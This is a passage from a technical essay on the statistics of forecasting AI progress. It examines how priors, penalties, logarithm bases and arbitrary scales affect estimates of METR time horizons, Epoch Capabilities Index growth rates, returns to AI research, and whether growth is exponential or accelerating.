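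Other quantities are far more sensitive to the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the task length at which an AI system's fitted curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. The crossing was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, because the Opus and human curves were nearly parallel, with slopes of 0.40 and 0.38. The author warns against taking the Opus number seriously, and it also relied on an Opus slope from before the correction. If removing the penalty raised that slope to 0.44 and cut Opus's 50% horizon by 20%, while the human curve stayed the same, the crossing would fall to about 50,000 minutes, or five weeks.

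### The base of the logarithm

The strength of the penalty also depended on the base of the logarithm METR used for task length, because changing the base rescales β. A curve that falls by 0.40 in log-odds per doubling of task length falls by 0.58 per factor of e and by 1.33 per factor of ten. The likelihood is the same in all three bases, but the penalty is proportional to β², so it increases with the base. Measuring tasks in hours instead of minutes would not have changed the penalty, since that subtracts the same constant from log h and log t.

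| Base of the logarithm | Slope of the same curve | Penalty β² | C needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 10 |
| e | 0.58 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.77 | 110 |

With C fixed at 10, switching to natural logarithms would have made the penalty twice as strong, and switching to base 10 would have made it 11 times as strong.

Kwa and colleagues write "log" without giving a base, but Nguyen and Fithian state that METR's regression uses base 2, and published numbers confirm this. At 80% success the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386, so with base 2 and a slope of β, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.386/β). Slopes of 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max give ratios of 11 and 5.2. A comment on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists the actual ratios as 10.64 and 5.36. Natural logarithms would have given 32 and 10.9.

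This can mislead anyone who reuses the slopes. METR gives the 80% horizon as h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is correct only when β is fitted with natural logarithms. Putting the fitted slope of 0.40 into that formula gives an 80% horizon about a third of the correct value.

Using an intercept instead of a horizon as the parameter can also change the posterior. Nguyen and Fithian write the log-odds of success as α − β·log₂ t, so the horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. Maximising the penalised likelihood gives the same curve in either form. In a full Bayesian fit, a constant density for α differs from a constant density for log₂ h by a factor of β, the Jacobian. If one curve is twice as steep as another, the constant prior on α therefore doubles its density relative to the other curve, compared with a constant prior on log₂ h.

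### Shrinking towards zero or towards the average

METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible. Each AI system now has its own slope, with effectively no prior on it. A prior centred on some other value might still improve the estimates.

METR tested this on held-out data. For each AI system and each family of tasks, it fitted the curve without the system's attempts on that family, predicted the results of those attempts, and scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so similar that a system's result on one can reveal its result on another. The model in which all systems share one slope, which is the limiting case of a pull towards the average, scored best on both measures among about a dozen alternatives, including several that did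 not assume a logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI systems, dividing 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They evaluated the predictions with four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the score for predictions close to 50% success with all tasks weighted equally, which is directly relevant to the 50% horizon.

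Sharing one slope across models changes the estimates for the newest systems more than the March correction did. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon implies a slope of about 0.41 when Opus 4.6 is fitted alone and 0.58 when the slope is shared. Pulling the slope towards zero moves the Opus 4.6 estimate away from the shared value, which predicts better.

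The individual slope is shallow partly because Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely improbable under a steep logistic curve, so a few of them can flatten the whole fit. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Using the same slope for all systems limits the influence of a few odd failures.

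Horizon estimates are also less sensitive to errors in the human times when models share a slope. METR added extra noise to these times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% when the model had its own slope but by only 6% with the shared slope, although METR stresses that the method is very uncertain.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that slopes have become shallower over time, which is a reason to let them differ between systems. If the finding is right, a single average would be too steep for the newest systems and would understate their 50% horizons. The evidence is weak, because the trend is noisy, it reached statistical significance across all companies only when Opus 4.5 was added to the data, and the slopes came from the penalised fits. But the held-out tests can't rule out the trend for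 long tasks, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. A normal prior centred on the average, with a small spread, would allow some variation while keeping a handful of tasks from determining a system's slope.

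## What happens when the quantity that grows has no natural unit?

A modeller can convert a prior from days to years, but two quantities in models of AI progress have no natural unit to convert from. These are latent ability, a score that a statistical model infers from successes and failures on many tests, and the level of technology in economic models of AI research. In both cases the modeller has to choose a scale before the growth rate has a numerical value, so a prior on the growth rate partly reflects the choice of scale.

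### Why the data leave the scale of ability open

Educational testers developed item-response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. Researchers now use it to compare AI systems that have taken different benchmarks. If p is an AI system's expected score on a benchmark, the usual model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = s·(C − D)

where C is the system's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and s a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

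Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues used this equation to place US Supreme Court judges on a scale from liberal to conservative. Their 2005 paper, *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, describes three changes that leave every predicted probability the same.

- Adding one constant to all abilities and all difficulties shifts the scale.
- Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by a constant, and dividing all slopes by it, stretches the scale.
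- Reversing the sign of every parameter turns the scale upside down. In ability tests, a modeller can rule this out by requiring positive slopes.

Until the modeller chooses a zero and a unit, a growth rate of one unit a year fits the data exactly as well as a growth rate of a thousand. The likelihood is therefore constant along lines of parameter values. If the priors are flat and unbounded, the posterior will be improper, however many scores the modeller collects.

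### Pinning a benchmark or two AI systems

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. It fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ability of the best systems then rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is one unit of log-odds on WinoGrande, so at this rate the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande multiply by e^0.55, or about 1.7, each year.

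The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses the same equation but fixes the scores of two AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best systems have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. A point is a twentieth of the difference between the two fixed scores, so this rate is about three quarters of that difference each year.

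The two growth rates are close when converted to the same unit. Ho and colleagues estimated an ability of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. That gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one unit is about 24 points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. The conversion is rough because the index uses different data and a different fitting method.

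A default prior affects estimates on the two scales very differently. If yearly growth has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the prior barely changes Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55, because their interval implies a standard error of about 0.056. If the index's estimate of 15 points a year has the same relative precision, its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the same prior cuts the estimate to 4.6 points a year. Converting a prior from days to years uses a factor known in advance, but the conversion factor between these two scales is an estimate that depends on how well the pinned systems did.

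The choice of benchmark also matters because slopes can differ a lot, although Ho and colleagues report only small changes when they pinned other benchmarks. On the index, the slope per point is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If Epoch AI gave WeirdML a slope of 1, growth of 15 points a year would become 1.2 units a year. If it gave ARC-AGI a slope of 1 instead, the same growth would become about 3.2 units a year.

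The index fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), so a line through the two rises by between 17 and 18 points a year, whatever the benchmark results. If the data had shown twice the gap between them and twice the growth everywhere else, the index's overall growth rate would still be 15 points a year. An outside view about how fast AI improves therefore cannot supply a prior in points, unless it is a view about progress relative to those two systems. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the absolute slope meaningless and treats only changes in slope as informative.

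Stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the ratio of two slopes measured on it. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth nearly doubled, from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards. Epoch AI found that growth on the index was about 90% faster after the same month. So a prior on the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one carries over between the two scales, but a prior on growth in units per year does not.

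An arbitrary unit is a good reason to use the scale-free prior for the growth rate. The prior's lower cut-off has no visible effect here, because the estimate from Ho and colleagues is almost ten standard errors above zero. For the amount of acceleration, though, the cut-off would matter as much as it does with time horizons.

### How anchors move uncertainty elsewhere

To calculate the index, Epoch AI first fits a Bayesian model on a raw scale. Abilities and difficulties have uniform priors between −50 and 50, the difficulties sum to zero, and the geometric mean of the slopes is 1. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts each posterior draw so that the two pinned systems score exactly 130 and 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's published results, GPT-5 scores 150.00 with no interval,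 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93 with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6.

The benchmarks did not measure GPT-5 more precisely than Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertainty about GPT-5 is now part of the intervals of all the other systems. If C₁ and C₂ are the raw abilities of the two anchors, a system with raw ability C gets the score

130 + 20·(C − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁)

An error in either anchor changes this score. The table assumes that the errors in all three raw abilities are independent, each with a standard deviation equivalent to one point.

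| Score of a system that is not an anchor | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 110 | 2.4 points |
| 140 | 1.2 points |
| 150 | 1.4 points |
| 170 | 2.4 points |

Uncertainty is smallest halfway between the anchors and increases outside them, which includes every system better than GPT-5. Errors in the anchors also affect all the scores together, so measuring more AI systems doesn't average them away. If GPT-5 happened to do one point better on the benchmarks than its ability warranted, the gap between the anchors is about 5% too wide, and every growth rate in points is about 5% too low. In the example, the anchors alone add an uncertainty of about 7% to any growth rate, or one point on a rate of 15. A modeller who fits a trend to published scores as if their errors were independent will leave out this uncertainty. Fitting the trend separately to each posterior draw includes it.

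Anchors can change as well. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the developers said they had pinned GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting to 150, but the later results give exactly 150 to its high setting. If the high setting had been one point above the medium one, the switch would have shrunk every difference on the scale by about 5%. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors, so a prior in points should be stated with its anchors.

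### A standard normal prior on abilities

A third option is to give the abilities a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bafumi and colleagues mention this option but prefer to leave the scale free during the fit and standardise afterwards. They subtract the average ability from every ability and difficulty, divide the results by the standard deviation of the abilities, and multiply the slopes by that standard deviation. Either way, the unit of ability is the spread among the people or AI systems in the data.

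If ability is measured in standard deviations across the AI systems in the data, the unit depends on which years the data cover. Suppose systems arrive evenly over L years and ability grows at a rate g that accounts for nearly all the differences between them. Their standard deviation is then gL/√12, so ability grows by √12/L standard deviations a year, however large g is. Adding older systems to extend the data from three years to six would halve this growth rate, from 1.15 to 0.58 standard deviations a year, even if the true speed of progress stayed the same. A prior on growth in these units would therefore mostly describe how the researchers collected their data.

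A prior centred on zero can also bend a straight trend, because it pulls abilities towards zero more strongly when the data measure them less precisely. If all abilities were measured equally well, they would shrink by the same factor and the trend would stay straight. But the oldest and newest systems are often measured worst, because many benchmarks are too hard for the old systems or too easy for the new ones. A new system may also have few scores on the benchmarks that are hard enough to measure its ability.

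Six AI systems released half a year apart might have true abilities that rise evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, with standard errors of 0.2 for the middle four and 0.5 for the first and last. A standard normal prior shrinks the middle four estimates toward zero by 4% and the other two by 20%. If the estimates equaled the true abilities before shrinkage, the fitted abilities would be −1.20, −0.87, −0.29, 0.29, 0.87 and 1.20.

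| System | True ability | Fitted ability | Increase from the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | −1.20 | |
| Second | −0.9 | −0.87 | 0.33 |
| Third | −0.3 | −0.29 | 0.58 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Sixth | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

Steady growth now looks like a slow start followed by a slowdown, and the latest step is 42% smaller than the one before. The size of the effect is illustrative, because a full fit would also adjust the difficulties and slopes. But a forecaster who extrapolates from the last few systems would be misled about the part of the trend that matters most.

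Bafumi and colleagues describe a more general prior that offers a remedy, in which the centre for each judge depends on the party of the president who nominated that judge. For AI systems, the centre could depend on the release date, so that the estimate for a poorly measured system is pulled towards the trend line instead of towards zero. But the measurements then depend on the assumed shape of the trend. If growth is accelerating, a straight-line prior will pull the estimates for the newest systems down towards the line and hide part of the acceleration.

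The index avoids both problems, because its priors on ability are flat over a very wide range and its fit uses no release dates. Ho and colleagues also used no dates, but they added a penalty of strength 0.1 on squared parameters and do not specify which parameters it covers. If it covers the abilities, it acts as a normal prior centred on zero, as METR's penalty on steepness did.

### Tying difficulty to human time

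METR fixes the scale by equating a task's difficulty with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In base 2, one unit is a doubling of task length, so a doubling time of 131 days means growth of 2.8 units a year. This unit doesn't depend on which AI systems are in the data, and forecasters can relate it to things they know, such as how long research projects take. But METR has to assume that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system.

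Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time t with a flexible increasing curve f, shared by all AI systems, so that the log-odds of success became α − β·f(log₂ t). The data also don't determine the scale of f, so they fixed it by setting f equal to log₂ t for the shortest and longest tasks.

The more elaborate of the two models lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve, with tasks from the same family sharing part of that variation. It also allows the outcomes of one AI system's repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. Under the simpler model, which treats attempts as independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore carry less information than eight independent trials, and a Bayesian model that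 ignores this gives the data too much weight relative to the prior.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to straight elsewhere. Within the flat region, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of any given length.

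Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models had better average scores than the shared-slope version on the same 12 held-out measures as in their comparison of METR's slopes. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4, and for most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The three models give almost the same curves for the strongest systems, so the choice among them affects estimates of past horizons more than current ones.

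The choice of unit matters for long-range forecasts because the tasks stop at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue for longer tasks, and the curve could become flat or steep again. They also note that human time predicts AI success less well in some other fields. For example, METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos.

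### Exponential growth depends on the scale

If human time and difficulty are related by a curve, steady growth on one scale is uneven growth on the other. Let u be the logarithm of the time horizon. If ability, measured on the scale of f, rises at a constant rate v, then u rises at the rate

v / f′(u)

where f′ is the steepness of the curve. If the curve is a quarter as steep in one region as elsewhere, the horizon doubles four times as fast while an AI system's ability passes through it, although the ability itself is growing as steadily as before. A forecaster could mistake this for an acceleration in AI progress, or mistake the return to normal for a slowdown. A prior centred on no acceleration in ability is therefore centred on some acceleration or deceleration in the horizon wherever f bends.

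This affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the abilities from their own model to match the logarithms of METR's horizons, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to the revised horizons that allow for the flat region. So METR's straight line appears to be good evidence for steady growth in ability, though its labels in minutes seem somewhat misleading in the middle of the range.

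Ho and colleagues linked the two kinds of scale directly. They fitted the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

to AI systems that had both an ability estimate and a METR horizon, and obtained an R² of 0.85. Growth of 0.55 ability units a year then multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, which is a doubling time of about four months. The same progress is a straight line in ability, an exponential curve in task length, and an S-curve in the score on any one benchmark, since scores level off as they approach 100%. The statement that AI progress is exponential is incomplete until it names the scale.

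Whether the trend in ability is a straight line depends partly on the curve that links ability to benchmark scores. Replacing the logistic curve can bend the trend, although stretching or shifting the ability scale can't. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight link cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the logistic (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) and performed similarly in cross-validation. The benchmark scores therefore provide little evidence about which link is right, and each link spaces the AI systems differently on the ability scale.

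Equal steps on an ability scale don't have to feel equal or be equally useful. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. But when Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they estimated a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many people found the second less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that their estimates for older systems are unreliable. A unit of log-odds on benchmarks may also not correspond to a fixed amount of what people value.

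To forecast when AI systems will complete month-long tasks, a modeller has to relate the prior to human time. They can put the prior on the growth of ability and add a separate one for the shape of f beyond 30 hours. This takes more work than extending METR's straight line, but it separates uncertainty about the pace of AI research from uncertainty about how much ability long tasks require.

### Replacing a technology level with one of its powers

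Economic models of AI research raise the same problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that help with AI research could cause a self-sustaining acceleration, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. The model has a technology level A, which nobody can observe, and three equations connect it to other quantities:

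dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

E = c·A^η

H = A^(−μ)

R is research output. E is efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute performs on tasks AI can do, and H is the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the human-only share by μ%. λ describes how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. These are not the event rate and steepness that λ and β stood for in earlier models.

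Now suppose another modeller measures technology as B = A^m, for some positive m. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = m·A^(m−1)·dA/dt = mδ·R^λ·A^(m−β) = mδ·R^λ·B^(1−β/m)

The equation keeps the same form, with β/m in place of β. In terms of B, the other two equations are E = c·B^(η/m) and H = B^(−μ/m). Thus η, μ and β are all divided by m, but research output, efficiency and the human-only share follow the same paths as before, so data on these three quantities cannot distinguish the two versions. Taking logarithms gives ln B = m·ln A, the same kind of stretch that an ability scale allows.

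Tadepalli shows that sustained acceleration depends on two ratios, which he calls the efficiency returns and the capability returns:

r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The parameter σ, which is below one, measures how easily progress on one research task can substitute for progress on another. Acceleration continues only if both ratios are above one. η, μ and β are all divided by the same m, so m cancels in both ratios. The table shows this cancellation for an invented example with λ = 0.6 and σ = 0.6.

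| Technology measured as | Its yearly growth (log units) | η | μ | β | r_E | r_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A² | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| √A | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A β of about 1 therefore indicates how hard ideas are to find only once the modeller has defined A. The exponent λ does not change with m, but it is hard to estimate separately from β because the data determine only the ratio λ/β when technology and research output both grow at constant rates.

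### Putting the prior on the ratios

A prior on a single elasticity can determine the result by accident. Suppose a modeller sets λ to 1 and gives β a uniform prior between 0 and 2. If the modeller defines technology as efficiency itself, η is 1 and r_E is 1/β, which has a 50% chance of exceeding one. If technology is the square root of efficiency, η is 2 and r_E is 2/β, so r_E is certain to exceed one under the same prior. If technology is the square of efficiency, the probability is 25%. The three versions describe the same world, and they would agree if the modeller had converted the range for β to 0 to 4 in the second and 0 to 1 in the third. Modellers can easily overlook this conversion because technology has no natural scale.

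A prior on r_E needs no conversion. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which is what earlier work on AI calls the returns to research, and researchers can estimate it without ever assigning a value to A. Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If this rate is constant, research output has to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, so

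λ·g_R = β·g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research output. Efficiency grows at the rate g_E = η·g_A and the human-only share shrinks at the rate g_H = μ·g_A. Substituting these into the two ratios removes the technology level altogether:

r_E = g_E/g_R

r_C = g_H/((1 − σ)·g_R)

Tadepalli therefore specifies distributions for observable growth rates and calculates both ratios from each draw. This also captures a dependence between r_E and r_C that separate priors would miss. Both have g_R in the denominator, so both are higher if research output has grown more slowly than the modeller thinks. σ still needs its own prior, because these growth rates contain no information about it.

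The human-only share is not directly observable either, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast it shrinks. He assumes that the share of research work in tasks longer than t falls in proportion to t^(−k) for long tasks, and that AI systems can do every task up to their horizon. The human-only share then shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon. If someone recorded the square of every task length instead, k would halve and the growth rate would double, leaving the product unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't require equal multiples of the horizon to be equally difficult, so the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't by itself count against it. But the flat region is a reason to doubt that horizon growth measured in one period will continue at the same rate when AI systems reach longer tasks.

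The observable ratios also depend on growth having been steady. Tadepalli's formulas assume a past period in which research output and technology grew at constant rates. If the growth rate of technology was itself rising by a proportion x each year, the balance becomes λ·g_R − β·g_A = x, and the true efficiency returns are

r_E = (g_E/g_R) / (1 − x/(λ·g_R))

In the invented example, research output grows at 0.83 log units a year, so λ·g_R is 0.5. If the growth rate of technology had been rising by 10% a year, efficiency would have grown at 0.8 log units a year, and the simple ratio would be 0.96, although the true value would still be 1.2. A modeller who assumed steady growth would conclude that efficiency was improving too slowly to sustain an acceleration, even though it was improving fast enough. The correction also depends on λ, which the modeller could ignore under steady growth, so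 a prior on the ratio alone is enough only if past growth was close to exponential.

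## Can the data tell exponential growth from accelerating growth?

METR's measurements fit exponential growth and accelerating growth about equally well. The most detailed evidence is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis Jonas Moss published in February 2026. Moss fitted several growth curves to the same task results and found that they nearly coincide over the past but reach the same milestones years apart. Forecasters therefore have to weight the curves largely on other grounds.

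### Four curves through the same results

Moss estimates the AI systems' abilities and the trend in one Bayesian model, so uncertainty about each system's ability carries over into the trend estimate. The model has three parts.

1. Each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a slope. Together they determine the probability of success, as in item-response models of benchmark scores.
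2. The average difficulty of a task rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Individual tasks vary around that line.
3. The average ability of AI systems follows a curve in their release dates. Individual systems vary around that curve.

The versions of the model differ only in the curve in the third part. A linear curve means exponential growth of the horizon. A quadratic curve adds a constant acceleration, a power law can bend upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off at a maximum ability. The table gives the mean dates, with 95% intervals, at which three of the curves reach horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss takes the 125-year milestone from the AI Futures Project's work on automated coders. The last column is calculated from the mean dates.

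| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Average doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | 2.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | 2.7 months |

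The saturating curve almost never reaches either milestone. All these dates are for the average system on the curve. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at METR's doubling time of 131 days gives a one-month horizon by September 2027, a year before the linear curve does, probably because the best systems are ahead of the average.

The forecast depends on how much weight each curve gets. Compared with using the linear curve alone, giving the quadratic curve 5% of the weight moves the expected date of a 125-year horizon about seven weeks earlier. Giving it 50% moves the date more than 15 months earlier.

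Moss compared the four curves using leave-one-out prediction. Their total log scores were within about six points of each other, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for every curve. The power law bent towards acceleration when it was free to bend either way, but the scores gave little reason to prefer it.

These scores are a weak test of the trend. The usual version of the method leaves out one AI system's result on one task. The system's results on all the other tasks then determine its ability almost completely, so the curve through the abilities hardly affects the prediction. A curve could be badly wrong about 2028 without lowering the score. Leaving out the newest systems would test the curve itself, but the series is too short to allow many such tests.

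### The singularity date

Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the likelihood must have been nearly the same for every date with much prior weight.

A rough calculation shows why. METR's January series has an average slope of 1.93 log units a year, and the standard error of the change in its growth rate is about 1.4. The second column below gives how much each singularity date implies the growth rate should rise over the series. The last two columns give the likelihood of that rise relative to a straight line, first if the series shows no bend and then if it bends upward by one standard error.

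| Singularity at the end of | Implied rise in growth rate | Relative likelihood, no bend observed | Relative likelihood, bend of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 2027 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| 2035 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

Within each column, the likelihoods for dates between 2027 and 2050 differ by little more than a factor of two. A forecaster who starts with most of the probability in either the 2030s or the 2040s will therefore still have most of it in that decade after updating. A flat prior does not remove this dependence on the prior, because the forecaster must still pick an arbitrary last date.

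The priors therefore deserved more attention than Moss gave them. Coding assistants chose them, their details are in the published code rather than the post, and Moss did no sensitivity analysis. He expected the priors to matter little because there is so much data. That is reasonable for the abilities and difficulties, which are estimated from thousands of attempts, but the shape of the curve is estimated from a small number of AI systems.

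It could matter whether the modeller lets the quadratic curve, which the post describes as accelerating growth, bend downwards. If the modeller allows only upward bends, with a constant prior density, the posterior mean acceleration is 0.8 standard errors even when the series is perfectly straight. That would shorten the doubling time at the end of METR's series from 131 days to about 102 without any evidence of acceleration.

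### Replies from METR

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that some of Moss's curves would probably fit the older systems badly. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older systems, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, but the combined series has a kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well.

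Most of the discussion concerned a different claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss found that tasks that take humans equally long vary greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An 80% horizon can therefore mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task, and it is shorter because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR reported 42 minutes.

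Kwa answered that METR's figure is close to the marginal horizon, since METR fits each curve to all the tasks of a given length, hard and easy. Moss withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, but doubted that its method gives the marginal horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's.

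Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both figures, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 1.3 log units. Moss's spread in difficulty is about 1.55 log units of human time, so estimation errors could account for roughly 70% of the variance in difficulty on tasks with estimated times. Barry's explanation is therefore plausible, and if he is right, Moss's marginal horizons are too short.

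The choice between the typical and marginal definitions affects the dates but does not help to choose a curve. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the linear curve and 11 months on the quadratic one. Moss also treats the human times as exactly known and acknowledges that this makes all the intervals too narrow.

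### A kink, a plateau and a hyperbola

A data science student who replied to Moss replaced the single curve with two straight lines. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was nearly eight times the slope before. The broken line received 64% of the weight and a single straight line 36% in a combination weighted to best predict held-out results. The student considered this a slight preference for the broken line.

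Growth speeds up in both the broken line and the quadratic curve, but their forecasts differ. With a break, the growth rate rose once and then stayed constant, so the forecast is exponential growth at the new rate. Under the quadratic curve, the growth rate keeps rising. Evidence that growth has accelerated since 2019 is therefore not enough to support a forecast that it will continue to accelerate.

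Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to the same horizon measurements for 15 leading systems. They found that its steepest point, after which growth slows, was on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they calculated the errors from the horizons rather than their logarithms, so the longest horizons dominate. A 20% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 750 to the sum of squares, while predicting 20 seconds instead of 2 for GPT-2 adds only 0.09. METR fitted its line to the logarithms, where every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason, and because they judged all the curves on the data used to fit them.

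Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's steepest point, had a horizon of 137 minutes, which implies a ceiling of less than five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, was 8 to 12 hours, depending on how METR fitted the slope.

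Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is

γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the capability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, the step-by-step working that AI companies began explicitly training models to do in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. Both follow S-curves between 0 and 1. The estimated steepest point is November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, a series of breakthroughs can keep growth roughly exponential, and growth stops when the breakthroughs stop.

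The prior may have produced much of the plateau. The model gives the horizon a ceiling of γ₁(1 + γ₂). Ge and colleagues give both parameters a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, restricted to positive values, and call it weakly informative. The errors they report make sense only if the horizons are in minutes. If the fit used minutes too, the prior probability of a ceiling above eight hours is about 0.3%, whereas with hours it would be nearly 90%. A ceiling of one working month would need both parameters to be about ten standard deviations from zero if horizons are measured in minutes, but only slightly more than one if they are measured in hours.

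Support for a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The paper compares an exponential and a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which convert AIC scores into shares that add up to one. The hyperbola received a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but only 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon.

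The definition itself tends to produce this acceleration. If the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with log t, the two lines cross at

log t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

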